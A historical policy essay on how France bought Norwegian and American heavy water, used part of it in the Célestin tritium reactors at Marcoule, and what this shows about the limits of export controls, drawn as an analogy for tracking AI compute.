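# French heavy-water purchases for tritium production as a precedent for tracking AI compute

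## Heavy water, tritium and AI chips

After the Second World War, the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), which ran both civilian and military nuclear work, bought heavy water from Norway and the United States for its reactors. Heavy water, in which most of the hydrogen is deuterium (hydrogen with one extra neutron), allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. According to published estimates, the CEA's stock eventually exceeded what its civilian reactors needed. In 1967 and 1968 it started two heavy-water reactors at Marcoule, in southern France, that made tritium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. The size of the excess and which promises covered it are still disputed.

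Heavy water and AI chips are both dual-use inputs, meaning that civilian and military projects both need them. The seller of either knows what it shipped and to whom, but knows much less about what the buyer does with the goods a few years later. This makes it difficult for governments to keep track of AI compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs artificial-intelligence models.

### How heavy water works

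In a reactor's chain reaction, a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, which releases about 2.5 new neutrons on average, and at least one of these has to split another nucleus for the reaction to continue. This is hard to achieve with natural uranium because only about one atom in 140 is uranium-235. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which captures neutrons in a certain range of energies without splitting. New neutrons start out above that range and pass through it as they slow down. A moderator is a substance of light atoms that slows neutrons by collision. If it brings them below that range before they meet uranium-238, they are far more likely to split uranium-235.

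A good moderator has to slow neutrons while absorbing few of them. Ordinary hydrogen slows them very well because its nucleus weighs about as much as a neutron, but it also captures them. Deuterium, the hydrogen in heavy water, already has an extra neutron and seldom captures another. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) recounts that by the end of 1939, scientists in Germany, France and the United States had all ranked moderators for natural uranium the same way. Heavy water offered the best chance, carbon in its purest form might just work, and ordinary water absorbed too many neutrons. Carbon has to be pure because traces of elements such as boron absorb neutrons. Ordinary water can work if the uranium is enriched, which means raising its share of uranium-235 enough to make up for the lost neutrons. Most power reactors now do this. France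 had no enrichment plant in the 1950s, so it built reactors moderated by graphite, a form of carbon, and others moderated by heavy water.

Heavy water is expensive because it is scarce and hard to separate from ordinary water. A tonne of ordinary water contains roughly 150 grams of it, so even a plant that captured every gram would have to process some 6,700 tonnes to obtain one tonne. The two are also nearly identical chemically. One way to separate them is electrolysis, in which an electric current splits water into hydrogen and oxygen. Ordinary hydrogen escapes a little more readily than deuterium, so the remaining water slowly becomes richer in deuterium. This takes a lot of electricity. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro could afford it because it had cheap hydroelectric power and was already splitting water on a huge scale to get hydrogen for nitrogen products. It began selling heavy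 water as a by-product in 1934. In early 1940 it was still the only company in the world making heavy water by the kilogram, at about 10 kilograms a month, and its stock of 200 kilograms was worth about $120,000.

Such scarcity helps a seller, who can know most of the other sources of supply. But heavy water can also be reused, which works against the seller. A reactor does not consume its moderator, so apart from leaks and handling losses, the same charge of heavy water lasts for years, and the owner can drain it and put it into a different reactor. Heavy water bought for a civilian project in one decade can therefore serve a military one in the next.

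### From lithium to tritium

Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen with two extra neutrons. Nature supplies only traces of it, so weapons programmes make it in reactors from lithium-6, the lighter of the two stable forms of lithium. A lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron and breaks into a tritium nucleus and a helium nucleus:

⁶Li + n → ³H + ⁴He

To make tritium, the operator leaves rods containing lithium in the reactor for months, then sends them to a plant that extracts the gas. Each fission releases an average of 2.5 neutrons. One sustains the chain reaction, and the rest escape, are absorbed by the reactor's own materials, or are captured by lithium, which yields tritium, or uranium-238, which turns into plutonium. Heavy water absorbs few neutrons, so using it as the moderator leaves more for the lithium and uranium. A little tritium also forms in the heavy water itself when deuterium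 captures a neutron, but lithium is the main source for weapons. A reactor with enriched fuel and ordinary water can irradiate lithium too. Heavy water was therefore a good route to tritium but not the only one, which limits what a seller could have prevented by refusing to supply it.

Weapons designers want tritium for boosting, a way of getting more energy out of the first stage of a nuclear weapon. *Militarization of Civil Nuclear Reactors* (2024), a chapter in the World Nuclear Industry Status Report, describes the process. Deuterium and tritium gas enters the hollow core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. The explosion compresses the gas until its nuclei fuse, releasing a burst of high-energy neutrons that split more of the core's nuclei before the core flies apart. A boosted weapon can therefore use less plutonium or uranium, and less conventional explosive, to reach the yield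 of around ten kilotons needed to ignite its second, thermonuclear stage.

Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so the fraction left after *t* years is 2^(−*t*/12.3), a loss of about 5.5% a year. Independent estimates for thermonuclear weapons range from two to four grams of tritium per warhead. If French warheads resemble these estimates, an arsenal of 300 at three grams each holds 900 grams and loses about 50 grams a year; at two or four grams each, the loss is about 33 or 66 grams. A state that relies on boosted weapons therefore has to keep a source of tritium, though it needs only small quantities. It can stop making plutonium-239 once it has enough, because that isotope has a half-life of some 24,000 years.

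### The Célestin reactors and Civaux

Two heavy-water reactors at Marcoule, the Célestins, were France's source of tritium for four decades. According to the *Countries* page on France from the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of nuclear experts, they became operational in 1967 and 1968 and shut down in December 2009. Tritium was their main product, but they also made 700 to 800 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, roughly a tenth of France's estimated total of seven tonnes, give or take one. Graphite reactors made most of the rest. The Célestins were therefore much more important for tritium than for plutonium, and France did not depend on them for the bomb itself, which it had first tested in 1960.

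In February 1996 France announced a definitive end to the production of fissile material for weapons, but the Célestins ran for nearly fourteen more years. The two facts are compatible because tritium cannot sustain a chain reaction and so does not count as fissile material. For the same reason, the World Nuclear Industry Status Report observes, international safeguards do not cover it.

France also used civilian reactors for military purposes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that Phénix, an experimental fast reactor that the Panel elsewhere describes as civilian, produced about 340 kilograms of plutonium for the weapons programme. France used its graphite power reactors for the same purpose. A foreign supplier who knew that its goods had gone to a civilian French reactor therefore knew little about how the reactor's products would be used.

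The newest French arrangement produces tritium in an ordinary power station. On 18 March 2024 the government announced that the two reactors at Civaux, in western France, would irradiate lithium for the CEA. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces said the idea had been under study since the 1990s and would not change electricity output. According to EDF (2024), the state-owned company that runs the plant, a ceramic containing lithium-6, sealed in a double metal casing, goes into tubes that run through the fuel assemblies. Each reactor has 205 assemblies, 73 of which hold control rods, and the lithium would take up a small part of the free positions in the others. After one operating cycle, EDF hands the lithium rods to the CEA, which extracts the tritium at its own site.

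A rough calculation suggests that part could be small. The American version of this scheme, at the Watts Bar power station in Tennessee, was expected to yield just under one gram of tritium per rod in an 18-month cycle. At that rate, replacing the decay of 900 grams would take around 80 rods per cycle, before any allowance for processing losses or a reserve. The free assemblies in one Civaux reactor have more than 3,000 tubes. Someone monitoring only the plant's electricity output would not detect the tritium production.

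EDF planned to submit its file to the nuclear safety authority in September 2024 and start trials in 2025. It presented Civaux as a backup to the state's existing means, and a company executive quoted in Bloomberg's *EDF to Produce Radioactive Material for France's Nuclear Weapons* spoke of a second source. It is less clear what the first source was, since the Célestins had closed more than fourteen years earlier. Tritium supply had become more pressing by March 2026, because President Macron had announced an increase in the number of warheads. The armed forces minister, Catherine Vautrin, then said that uranium and plutonium from dismantled warheads would suffice for the new ones, but that tritium could not be recycled and the president had launched a dedicated national programme to secure it. International Panel on Fissile Materials' *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials*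 (2026) links her remark to the Civaux plan and reports no result from the 2025 trials.

Vautrin's phrase "cannot be recycled" needs some qualification, because the United States met its reduced needs after the Cold War with tritium from dismantled warheads. But old warheads supply less because tritium decays. About one seventh of the tritium in a warhead that France retired in 1991 was left by 2026.

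Civaux also revives an old problem with imported uranium. Some countries sell uranium only under a peaceful-use pledge, in which the buyer promises not to use it, or anything made with it, for weapons. The World Nuclear Industry Status Report asks whether uranium that France bought from Australia or Canada on such terms may fuel a reactor that is also making tritium. American policy treats this as forbidden, so the operator of Watts Bar has had to rely on fuel from a shrinking military stock of highly enriched uranium. The uranium in such a reactor never goes into a weapon. It only supplies neutrons, much as heavy water only saves them, so a pledge has to be worded carefully to cover this use.

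### AI chips, training and rented computing power

The AI model behind a chatbot consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training finds good values for the parameters. The developer's computers predict the next fragment of a word in a text, compare the prediction with the real text and shift every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and they repeat this over trillions of fragments. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a request. Developers train a model in long, concentrated bursts and run it for as long as it has users.

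Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions that a machine can do side by side. An AI chip is a processor built for this, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit, a type of chip that first served video games). Engineers count the work in FLOP: one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each fragment of text, and running the model takes about two. A model with 100 billion parameters and ten trillion fragments of training text then needs

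6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Suppose that a chip can do 10¹⁵ FLOP a second and achieves 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips finish the training run in about 17 days, and one thousand take a little under six months. Because a buyer can trade chips for time within wide limits, an inspector can't tell from the number of chips in an order how large a model the buyer can train, or whether the buyer will train one at all. The buyer could instead use the same chips for those months to answer customers' questions or simulate the weather.

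An AI developer can rent chips by the hour from a cloud company instead of buying them. The customer, who may be in another country, sends programs and data to the company's data centre over the internet. No chip changes hands or crosses a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. But the provider keeps control of the machines and can cut off a customer's access, whereas a seller of heavy water could not stop a buyer from using what had already been delivered.

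Heavy water and AI chips also differ in ways that matter for control. Using heavy water in a weapons programme requires a suitable reactor, which takes years to build and is hard to hide. Switching a cluster of chips from civilian to military work requires only different software and can take minutes. However, chips carry serial numbers, which makes them easier to tell apart than litres of heavy water, and they fall behind newer models within a few years, while heavy water keeps its value for decades.

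### What a seller can learn or prevent

Point-of-sale controls, such as a licence, a check on the buyer or a signed promise, apply when the seller has the most leverage, since it can still refuse to sell. A very early example involved heavy water. In January 1940 the German chemical group I.G. Farben ordered 25 kilograms from Norsk Hydro, offered to buy the entire stock and asked about raising production tenfold. Norsk Hydro asked what such quantities were for. I.G. Farben avoided the question, and Norsk Hydro refused the offer. Weeks later a French envoy told Norsk Hydro's general manager that France needed heavy water for defence, and the manager lent France the whole stock, 185.5 kilograms, free of charge.

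The company did learn something from the size of the order and the missing answer, and its refusal to sell kept the stock out of German hands. But it then supplied a buyer who openly stated a military purpose. Its manager favoured the Allies, and a French bank controlled a majority interest in the firm. The control let the company choose between customers but did not separate civilian from military use.

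Separating the two is harder, because a buyer with an acceptable purpose today can change it later. A check at the moment of sale can miss diversion, in which the buyer later moves the good to a user or a use that the seller did not approve. A buyer can also keep its promise to put restricted supplies into civilian work and still free its unrestricted supplies for weapons, which is called substitution.

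The French case is further complicated because France was an ally of both its suppliers. All three countries were founding members of NATO in 1949. Njølstad and colleagues describe Norway in the 1940s and 1950s as willing to help a French nuclear effort with military connections, and find that its export policy aimed chiefly at keeping nuclear goods from the Communist bloc. Bertrand Goldschmidt, a former senior CEA official who contributed to their volume, regarded the Norwegian deliveries of the late 1940s as indispensable to France's early work on plutonium. Because of secrecy about some of the large sales, historians cannot say when Norway tightened its rules or how strictly it applied them. After France's 1960 nuclear test, every supplier must have known that the CEA made weapons. A seller that failed to learn what France intended may have been unable to find out, or may have preferred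 not to press an ally. Only the first explanation would be evidence about the limits of control at the point of sale.

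## Setting the terms of sale: Norway, the United States and France

Norway agreed to supply France with heavy water six times between 1940 and the 1960s, and each time it could have asked how France would use it. The fullest account of what Norway did ask comes from Bertrand Goldschmidt, the former CEA official, in the volume by Njølstad and colleagues. Goldschmidt knew the deals from the buyer's side and reproduces none of the contracts, so the deals may have included conditions he doesn't mention.

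| Agreement | Quantity | Price | Conditions in Goldschmidt's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1940 | 185.5 kg | Free loan; France paid 1.50 kroner a gram in 1946 | France to buy or return the water after the war; Norsk Hydro to receive 15% of profits from resulting technology |
| March 1946 | 5 tonnes, then 7 | 1.35 kroner a gram | No conflict with any future international law on atomic energy |
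| 1950 | 4 tonnes | Unknown | Norway to know the location and use; France to supply graphite for Norway's own reactor |
| 1954 | 10 tonnes | $95 a pound | Price tied to the dollar |
| June 1956 | 10 tonnes | 1 krone a gram, or $64 a pound | Use by the CEA; Norsk Hydro's consent to any resale outside France |
| About 1962 | 75 tonnes, with deliveries until 1970 | Probably $28 a pound | None |

### From a wartime loan to a commercial contract

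As part of the 1940 loan, Norsk Hydro agreed that if the first experiments succeeded, it would reserve all its future output for France for a period of France's choosing. In April 1945 the French envoy, Jacques Allier, told the Norwegian government in exile that France had chosen ten years from the end of the war. The prime minister noted this without objecting. That autumn the foreign minister, Trygve Lie, found ten years far too ambitious and agreed instead to sell five tonnes, the least the French had asked for and probably enough for a first reactor.

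Lie and the French also understood that the sale should not contravene any future international law on atomic energy. No such law existed, so the condition did not restrict France at the time. Governments began to write such rules in the late 1950s through the new International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and France had a say in them. *Norway's Nuclear Odyssey* (Forland 1997), a history that draws on Norwegian, British and American archives, reports that the United States wanted the rules to cover heavy water and that France was strongly against it.

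In 1950 Norway agreed to sell France four tonnes of heavy water on condition that France gave priority to delivering four tonnes of graphite. Norway was building a reactor at Kjeller, near Oslo, and needed pure graphite for the layer that reflects escaping neutrons back into the core. Norway also asked for information for the first time, and the contract entitled it to know where France would use the water and for what. The answer was the second French reactor, which started in 1952. This right was much weaker than a right to approve the use, and Goldschmidt mentions nothing that allowed Norway to reject or check the answer.

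From 1950 the contracts also needed the approval of Gunnar Randers, the physicist who ran the Norwegian Institute for Atomic Energy. Randers was hardly neutral, since he depended on French graphite and advice for Kjeller, had close personal ties with the CEA and hoped to make Norway a leading exporter of nuclear materials. Forland finds it striking that the Norwegian government left nuclear trade to its technical experts for so long.

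In October 1949 Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the CEA, offered Norway uranium for Kjeller in return for a formal cooperation agreement. The Norwegian defence ministry ruled the agreement out in March 1950 because it feared harmful consequences. Norwegian officials expected a hostile American reaction, partly because Joliot-Curie was a Communist, and Randers disliked the secrecy that the French wanted. Although the Norwegians were wary of a public partnership with the French programme, they continued to sell it heavy water.

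The June 1956 contract had the most elaborate terms. The CEA had to use the water itself and could not sell it outside France without Norsk Hydro's agreement. Norsk Hydro could withhold agreement only for valid reasons, and would then have to buy the water back at an agreed price. These terms look more like a company's protection of its market than a government's safeguard against weapons. The contract also did not specify what the CEA could use the water for, and since the CEA did both civilian and military work, requiring it to be the user ruled out very little.

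Even the resale condition lasted less than two years. The CEA had wanted the ten tonnes for a submarine engine. After the engine project failed, it asked in March 1958 to cancel the order. Norsk Hydro refused, but it had to let the CEA resell the water to any country except those under the Western embargoes on the Soviet bloc and China.

### The American offer

Until 1955 Norsk Hydro had little competition for foreign customers. The United States had its own heavy-water plants, but in November 1945 it had agreed with Britain and Canada to keep nuclear technology secret and to buy up the uranium available in the West. The three countries did not try to buy up Norway's heavy water, which Goldschmidt considers fortunate for France.

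The United States then began to sell heavy water to friendly countries for research reactors under Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. The American price was $28 a pound, less than a third of what France had agreed to pay Norway the year before. American plants made hundreds of tonnes a year and Norsk Hydro about 30, so the Norwegian company could not compete on cost.

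American officials had several reasons for selling so cheaply. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) argued that low prices would help other countries develop nuclear power and make it competitive with other energy sources sooner. Forland also found a letter in which the British scientist J.V. Dunworth described the price as a way of "fixing" Randers, whose ambitions had irritated the Americans. The State Department foresaw a "severe blow" to Norway and decided to warn it in advance.

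Gary Milhollin, an American law professor who campaigned for stricter nuclear export controls, wrote in *Heavy Water Cheaters* (Foreign Policy, 1987) that three conditions covered all the heavy water France imported from the United States between 1956 and 1967. France pledged to use the water peacefully, promised not to re-export it and accepted inspection by Euratom, the nuclear agency of the European Common Market.

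The earliest of these sales probably had looser terms at first, and inspections may have begun only after the heavy water started to arrive. The CEA ordered 30 tonnes in mid-1955 for delivery from 1956, but Euratom was not established until 1958. The United States did not yet have a general cooperation agreement with France either; the Atomic Energy Commission approved a draft in May 1956 (AEC, 1956).

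Other American sales from these years suggest that the commission was still working out what to ask for:

- **Italy.** In March 1955 the commission approved a sale in principle and wanted a confidential clause under which Italy would return the plutonium made with the water. The memo, AEC (1955), also allowed American negotiators to use heavy water as a bargaining point in buying Italian mercury.
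- **India.** In approving 11 tons on top of an earlier 10, the AEC had the contract specify the use. But Forland reports that the United States had not insisted on controlling how India used the water.
- **Sweden.** AEC staff first wanted a safeguards agreement, meaning one with inspection or similar checks, before any sale of 26 tonnes. They then dropped the demand. According to the minutes, the AEC settled for an assurance that the Swedish company would use the water in civilian reactors in Sweden and would not resell it.

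According to the Swedish minutes, AEC staff were to make up for the missing agreement by proposing a clause that would apply the terms of any later power-reactor agreement to the water already sold. This was sensible, because it would let a supplier sell first and tighten its conditions afterwards, provided that the buyer signed the later agreement. The staff were still preparing a study of the general policy for distributing heavy water abroad, according to the same minutes, so the United States was selling heavy water by the tens of tonnes before it had settled its rules for doing so.

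Norway also bought American heavy water. The AEC approved 12 tons for it under a bilateral agreement on power reactors. When a second Norwegian reactor opened at Halden in 1959, it ran on cheap American water, and Norsk Hydro kept its own expensive product for export. *Israeli A-Bombs and Norwegian Heavy Water*, a talk by Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project, puts the amount for Halden at 16 tons and notes that Norway could then sell more of its own water, at a higher price and usually without the inspection rights that went with American supplies. Norway was substituting American water for its own, although its purpose was commercial.

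### Why some buyers paid more

The evidence suggests that some buyers chose Norwegian heavy water, even if American water was cheaper, because Norway asked them fewer questions. It does not support that explanation for every sale.

It does not apply to the 1954 contract. France agreed to pay $95 a pound, a year before the American offer, because it had no cheaper supplier at the time. Norsk Hydro then cut its price by about a third, to $64, for the contract of June 1956. The 1956 contract is the only one in the French series in which the CEA clearly paid more than the American price. The difference was nearly $800,000 on ten tonnes.

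According to Goldschmidt, the CEA wanted this batch for the engine of a naval submarine, and Norway was the only source because the United States was offering heavy water only for research reactors. The CEA was therefore paying for a use that the American offer excluded, which is not quite the same as paying to avoid inspectors. It is unclear whether the contract mentioned the submarine. If Norway still had the right it obtained in 1950 to know how its water was used, it presumably learned of a military purpose and did not object. However, a submarine engine is not a weapon, and Norway had its own plans for nuclear ships.

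The events of 1958 also suggest that France was not yet paying extra to build up an unrestricted reserve for its weapons programme. After the submarine engine was abandoned, the CEA tried to get out of buying the ten tonnes of water it had on order, even though it could have used the water largely as it liked. Either it had no military use for the water yet, or it did not think that freedom from American conditions was worth paying more than twice the American price.

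The clearest evidence for the explanation comes from another buyer, Israel, which bought Norwegian heavy water in 1959. *Film shows how Israel got heavy water from Norway*, a Jerusalem Post report by Freytag, describes a declassified note about the purchase by Hans Engen, state secretary at the Norwegian foreign ministry. Engen asked why Israel would pay twice the American price. He concluded that it wanted to avoid strict American inspection, and that a purely civilian buyer would have had no reason to do so. Engen thus treated the price as a warning sign, but Norway went ahead with the sale, on terms that included a right of inspection.

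Norsk Hydro did not need many such customers, because it made about 25 tonnes a year in 1956 and was so heavily booked that it could not promise France ten tonnes before the end of 1958. Some buyers may have wanted a second supplier, or have been unable to get American approval in time. Still, the American offer was likely to change who bought from Norway. A customer with a research reactor and nothing to hide could save a great deal by buying American, so the customers who still paid the Norwegian price would more often be ones the American conditions did not suit. The American terms made American sales safer but may have made Norway's riskier.

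Price stopped being a clue in 1962, when Norsk Hydro cut its price to $28 and buyers could get Norwegian conditions at the American price. Goldschmidt thinks the company had probably paid off its plant by then. This was also when France began to buy in bulk. The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* records a meeting around 1960 at which the CEA's high commissioner, Francis Perrin, referred to talks about buying or borrowing 100 tons of American water for EL-4, a prototype power reactor in Brittany. The CEA ordered 75 tonnes from Norway. Goldschmidt writes that it was then building the two tritium reactors at Marcoule, a research reactor in Grenoble and EL-4, and that French, American and Norwegian heavy water together met their needs, but he does not say which water went into which reactor.

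### What France promised Norway

Whether France was free to use Norwegian water for tritium depends on documents that Norway has kept secret. In 1987 Per Paust, a spokesman for the Norwegian foreign ministry, told Milhollin that Norway had received no overall pledge of peaceful use from France. Norway also had no inspection rights, according to Milhollin's Foreign Policy article. Paust said Norway did have a promise that France would not re-export the water without Norwegian permission, and a series of end-use certificates, which are signed statements of what each shipment was for. The ministry said it could hold France to the uses in the certificates but would not disclose them. France declined to comment.

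This departed from Norway's stated policy of requiring a peaceful-use guarantee for every export of heavy water. But it fits Goldschmidt's account, which describes the conditions of several contracts and mentions no such guarantee. Goldschmidt had helped to run the French programme and Milhollin was attacking it, so their agreement makes it likely that France gave no general pledge.

Milhollin thought that either Norway had knowingly helped France to make hydrogen bombs or France had broken a series of promises that Norway had not bothered to enforce. Other explanations are possible, depending on how the certificates were worded. If a certificate read "for the EL-4 reactor" and Norway could hold France to it, moving that shipment to Marcoule would have been a breach. If the certificate stated only that the CEA would use the water in its reactors, as the 1956 contract more or less did, the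 tritium reactors were covered and France broke no promise. Norwegian officials could have accepted such a phrase without knowing of any plan for tritium. Every certificate may also have been specific and true, with France meeting its military needs from other shipments or other suppliers.

A certificate can do much more than describe a use. The Norwegian government's *End-User Statement* (1998), a standard form, requires the buyer to give the address and the civilian application, and to certify that to its knowledge the application has no relation to weapons of mass destruction. The buyer also agrees not to move, re-export or repurpose the goods without Norwegian consent, and to allow visits without notice. If the French certificates of the 1960s contained similar terms, the lack of an overall pledge would hardly matter. Nothing in the known record suggests that they did. The certificates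 may have originated in the 1950 contract's right to information, which was far more limited than these terms.

Paust described the re-export promise as one made to Norway that covered the heavy water in general. But according to Goldschmidt, the 1956 contract gave the right of consent to Norsk Hydro, a company, which largely gave it up for those ten tonnes in 1958. Neither of the embargoes that still applied covered Israel. Anyone alleging that France secretly passed Norwegian water to Israel around 1960 would therefore have to establish which batch it came from before they could show a broken promise. JTA's *Norway mulls probe of how its heavy water was used by Israel* reported that the foreign ministry said it would look into whether France had sold Norwegian water to Israel.

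In *How Many Norwegian A-Bombs Do You Have?* (1987), an article in the Norwegian newspaper Arbeiderbladet, Milhollin called on the government to reveal how much heavy water it had sold to France and on what terms. There is no sign that it has ever released the certificates. The Norwegian government's *Regulations Relating to the Export of Heavy Water* (1989) prohibit exports and bar Norwegian residents and companies from helping to sell heavy water between two foreign countries. The ban removed the need for certificates, but it came nearly twenty years after the last delivery to France.

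### What a refusal would have changed

Of the heavy-water sales to France, the seven tonnes of the late 1940s are the most likely to have changed history. France had very little uranium at the time. It had hidden eight tonnes of Belgian uranium oxide in Morocco during the war, and the Anglo-American purchasing policy kept it from buying more. With heavy water, about half of that stock was enough for the first French reactor, which started in December 1948. A graphite-moderated reactor would have needed nearly ten times as much uranium, close to 40 tonnes, and France discovered its own uranium ore only in late 1948.

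Goldschmidt concludes that without the Norwegian water the CEA would have taken at least three more years to build its first reactor, finishing at the end of 1951 or later. He thinks this would have delayed the five-year nuclear plan, which parliament adopted in 1952, by the same amount. The uranium figures make a delay of roughly this length believable. It would have set back experience and prestige more than the production of bomb material, because the first reactor produced almost no power.

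It is much less certain that a delayed reactor would have delayed or prevented a French bomb. In the mid-1950s the CEA's supporters had to defeat politicians who favoured European integration and opposed a French weapons programme because it discriminated against West Germany. Goldschmidt asks whether a weaker CEA would still have won, and leaves the question open. Forland states more firmly that Norwegian heavy water helped France get nuclear weapons sooner, but she cites Goldschmidt for this. She also gives a reason to think that refusals could backfire. Norway's rejection of a formal partnership and, more importantly, Canada's refusal to sell uranium without safeguards added to France's resentment of its allies, which later influenced de Gaulle's nuclear policy.

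None of this applies to the 75 tonnes of the 1960s. By 1962 France had tested a bomb, was mining its own uranium, had graphite reactors making plutonium and was building its own heavy-water plant. According to Foreign Policy, that plant opened at Mazingarbe, in northern France, in December 1967 and could make 20 to 25 tonnes a year. At full output it would have taken three to four years, until about 1971, to replace the 75 tonnes. This is a rough upper limit on the delay to the tritium reactors, because some of the Norwegian water arrived after both had started, and France could have borrowed heavy water from a civilian reactor or irradiated lithium in another type of reactor. A Norwegian refusal would probably have delayed France's tritium production and made it more expensive, but not prevented it.

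Norway could also have kept selling but asked for the same pledge as the United States did. Before Mazingarbe opened, this could have had nearly the same effect as a refusal, because France would have had no large foreign supply that it was free to use for weapons. It would have had to break a promise to an ally or wait for its own plant. The effect of the American conditions depended on Norway's, because each tonne that Norway sold without a pledge could go to Marcoule while American water filled the civilian reactors. How much this helped the CEA depends on the quantities, and Goldschmidt's and Milhollin's figures for Norwegian deliveries alone differ by at least 35 tonnes.

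## Comparing purchases with civilian need: the French heavy-water balance

Outsiders can estimate a buyer's unexplained stock without seeing its contracts or entering its reactors. They add up what the buyer has acquired and subtract what its known uses require, a comparison called a material balance. Milhollin drew one up for French heavy water in his 1987 Foreign Policy article, twenty years after the first Célestin reactor started. He found that France had imported about twice as much as its civilian reactors needed, and concluded that the surplus had gone into the Célestins. His result depends mostly on how much heavy water Norway delivered and how much the Célestins held, both of which are uncertain.

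### Milhollin's calculation

EL in the reactors' names stands for *eau lourde*, French for heavy water. Aquilon was a critical assembly, a test reactor that only just sustains a chain reaction.

| Item | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Imports from Norway, 1950–1965 | more than 140 |
| Imports from the United States, 1956–1967 | 168 |
| **Total imports** | **more than 308** |
| EL-1 (1948) | 4.7 |
| EL-2 (1952) | 6 |
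| Aquilon (1956) | at most 17 |
| EL-3 (1957) | 4.1 |
| EL-4 (1965) | at most 115 |
| Losses and rounding | about 3 |
| **Civilian need** | **about 150** |
| **Unexplained stock** | **about 158** |
| Estimated need of the two Célestins | 120–160 |

Several entries in the table are upper or lower limits, and the surplus may have been larger than they suggest. Norway may have delivered more than 140 tonnes, and Aquilon and EL-4 may have needed less than the table allows. Milhollin's allowance for losses, however, makes the surplus look slightly larger. He added 1% once, although he wrote elsewhere in his article that power reactors normally lose 1% a year. At that rate, the five reactors would have lost about six tonnes between their start dates and 1967. Using that figure in place of his allowance would reduce the surplus from 158 tonnes to about 155.

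The uses that he left out matter more. The Grenoble research reactor was not running when Célestin I started, but the CEA may already have been buying water for it. The ten tonnes that Norway sold for the abandoned submarine engine may have left France, since the CEA had won the right to resell them. The French journalist Pierre Péan wrote that France secretly sent Israel a few tonnes in 1960, and Milhollin thought it could have been as much as 18 tonnes. Any water that France resold or gave away was not available for the Célestins in 1967. These uses could probably explain a few tens of tonnes of the surplus, but hardly all of it.

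The Norwegian entry is the weakest. Milhollin attributed the 140 tonnes to unnamed "reliable Norwegian sources". The only published report he could cite, from the Norwegian newspaper Dagen in April 1987, gave a figure of more than 100 tonnes for the 1950s and 1960s, which is compatible with 140 tonnes but equally with a much lower number.

### How much water the Célestins held

Milhollin had no figure for the Célestins' heavy water, so he scaled it from their power. EL-3 used about 0.3 tonnes for each megawatt of heat it produced, and EL-4 about 0.4 tonnes. Each Célestin produced 200 megawatts, which gives

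200 × 0.3 = 60 tonnes to 200 × 0.4 = 80 tonnes

per reactor, or 120 to 160 tonnes for the pair. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *French Nuclear Facilities* (2001), an online reference page, puts the power at 190 megawatts each, which would lower the range only to 114–152 tonnes.

The bigger problem is that the amount of heavy water a reactor needs is not proportional to its power. The amount needed as moderator depends on the size and spacing of the fuel, and a richer fuel can sustain a chain reaction in a smaller core. The power depends on how fast the coolant can remove heat. Milhollin himself pointed out that thinner fuel rods can quadruple a reactor's power. For the Israeli reactor at Dimona, he used a ratio of 0.75 tonnes per megawatt from an Indian natural-uranium reactor. That ratio would give 300 tonnes for the two Célestins reactors, almost as much as France's entire imports.

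He chose the lower ratio on the grounds that EL-3, EL-4 and the Célestins all used enriched uranium. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, however, the Célestins started on plutonium fuel and changed to enriched uranium later. Plutonium also allows a compact core, so his choice still makes sense, but EL-3 and EL-4 are not an exact match for the first fill.

Power reactors of the time varied just as widely in how much heavy water they needed. *Heavy Water Production* (Levins, 1970), a review for the Australian Atomic Energy Commission, gives about one tonne per megawatt of electricity for Canadian reactors that used heavy water as both moderator and coolant, and 0.26 tonnes for a British design with slightly enriched fuel and ordinary water as the coolant. If a reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity, these figures correspond to roughly 0.3 and 0.09 tonnes per megawatt of heat.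 The Célestins were closer to the Canadian type because they also used heavy water for cooling, so 0.3 is a reasonable guess for them, but it remains uncertain because the two reactors were designed to make tritium rather than electricity.

Goldschmidt, in the volume by Njølstad and colleagues, writes that the four reactors of the 1960s (the two Célestins, EL-4 and Grenoble) needed about 250 tonnes of heavy water altogether. If EL-4 took the full 115 tonnes that Milhollin allowed for it, about 135 tonnes would have remained for Grenoble and the Célestins. The two Célestins together would then have held less than that, which puts them in the lower half of Milhollin's range. They could have held more only if EL-4 held less.

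The close match between a surplus of 158 tonnes and a need of 120 to 160 tonnes is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because an error of a few tens of tonnes in either number would eliminate it. Milhollin's broader finding that French imports exceeded civilian need is more reliable. Even if Norway delivered only 100 tonnes, imports exceeded his estimate of that need by more than 100 tonnes.

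### Why French production came too late

Heavy water made in France would have avoided the question, because it carried no promise to anyone, but the French plant at Mazingarbe opened too late and was too small to fill the Célestins. Célestin I first sustained a chain reaction on 15 May 1967, seven months before the plant opened, and Célestin II followed on 30 October 1968. By then the plant would have made about 21 tonnes if it had run for ten months at its full rate of 25 tonnes a year. That is roughly a third of what Milhollin thought one reactor needed. The real amount was probably smaller, because the plant reached 90% of its capacity only in its second year. According to Foreign Policy, both reactors went to full power immediately after starting, so neither could have waited for the plant to make more.

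Levins, writing for engineers seventeen years before Milhollin, confirms the opening year and the capacity of 25 tonnes. The review also explains why France could not simply run the plant harder. Mazingarbe took its deuterium from hydrogen that a fertiliser works had prepared for making ammonia. The hydrogen passed through liquid ammonia containing a catalyst, potassium amide, and much of its deuterium moved into the liquid. The plant then broke some of this ammonia back down into gas and sent it through the towers again to raise the concentration. Distillation completed the enrichment. The hydrogen was the only source of deuterium, and making 100 tonnes of heavy water a year required the hydrogen supply of a works producing 1,500 tonnes of ammonia a day. At the same ratio, Mazingarbe's 25 tonnes required the hydrogen for about 375 tonnes of ammonia a day. To make more heavy water, France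 would have needed a bigger ammonia works or a second one.

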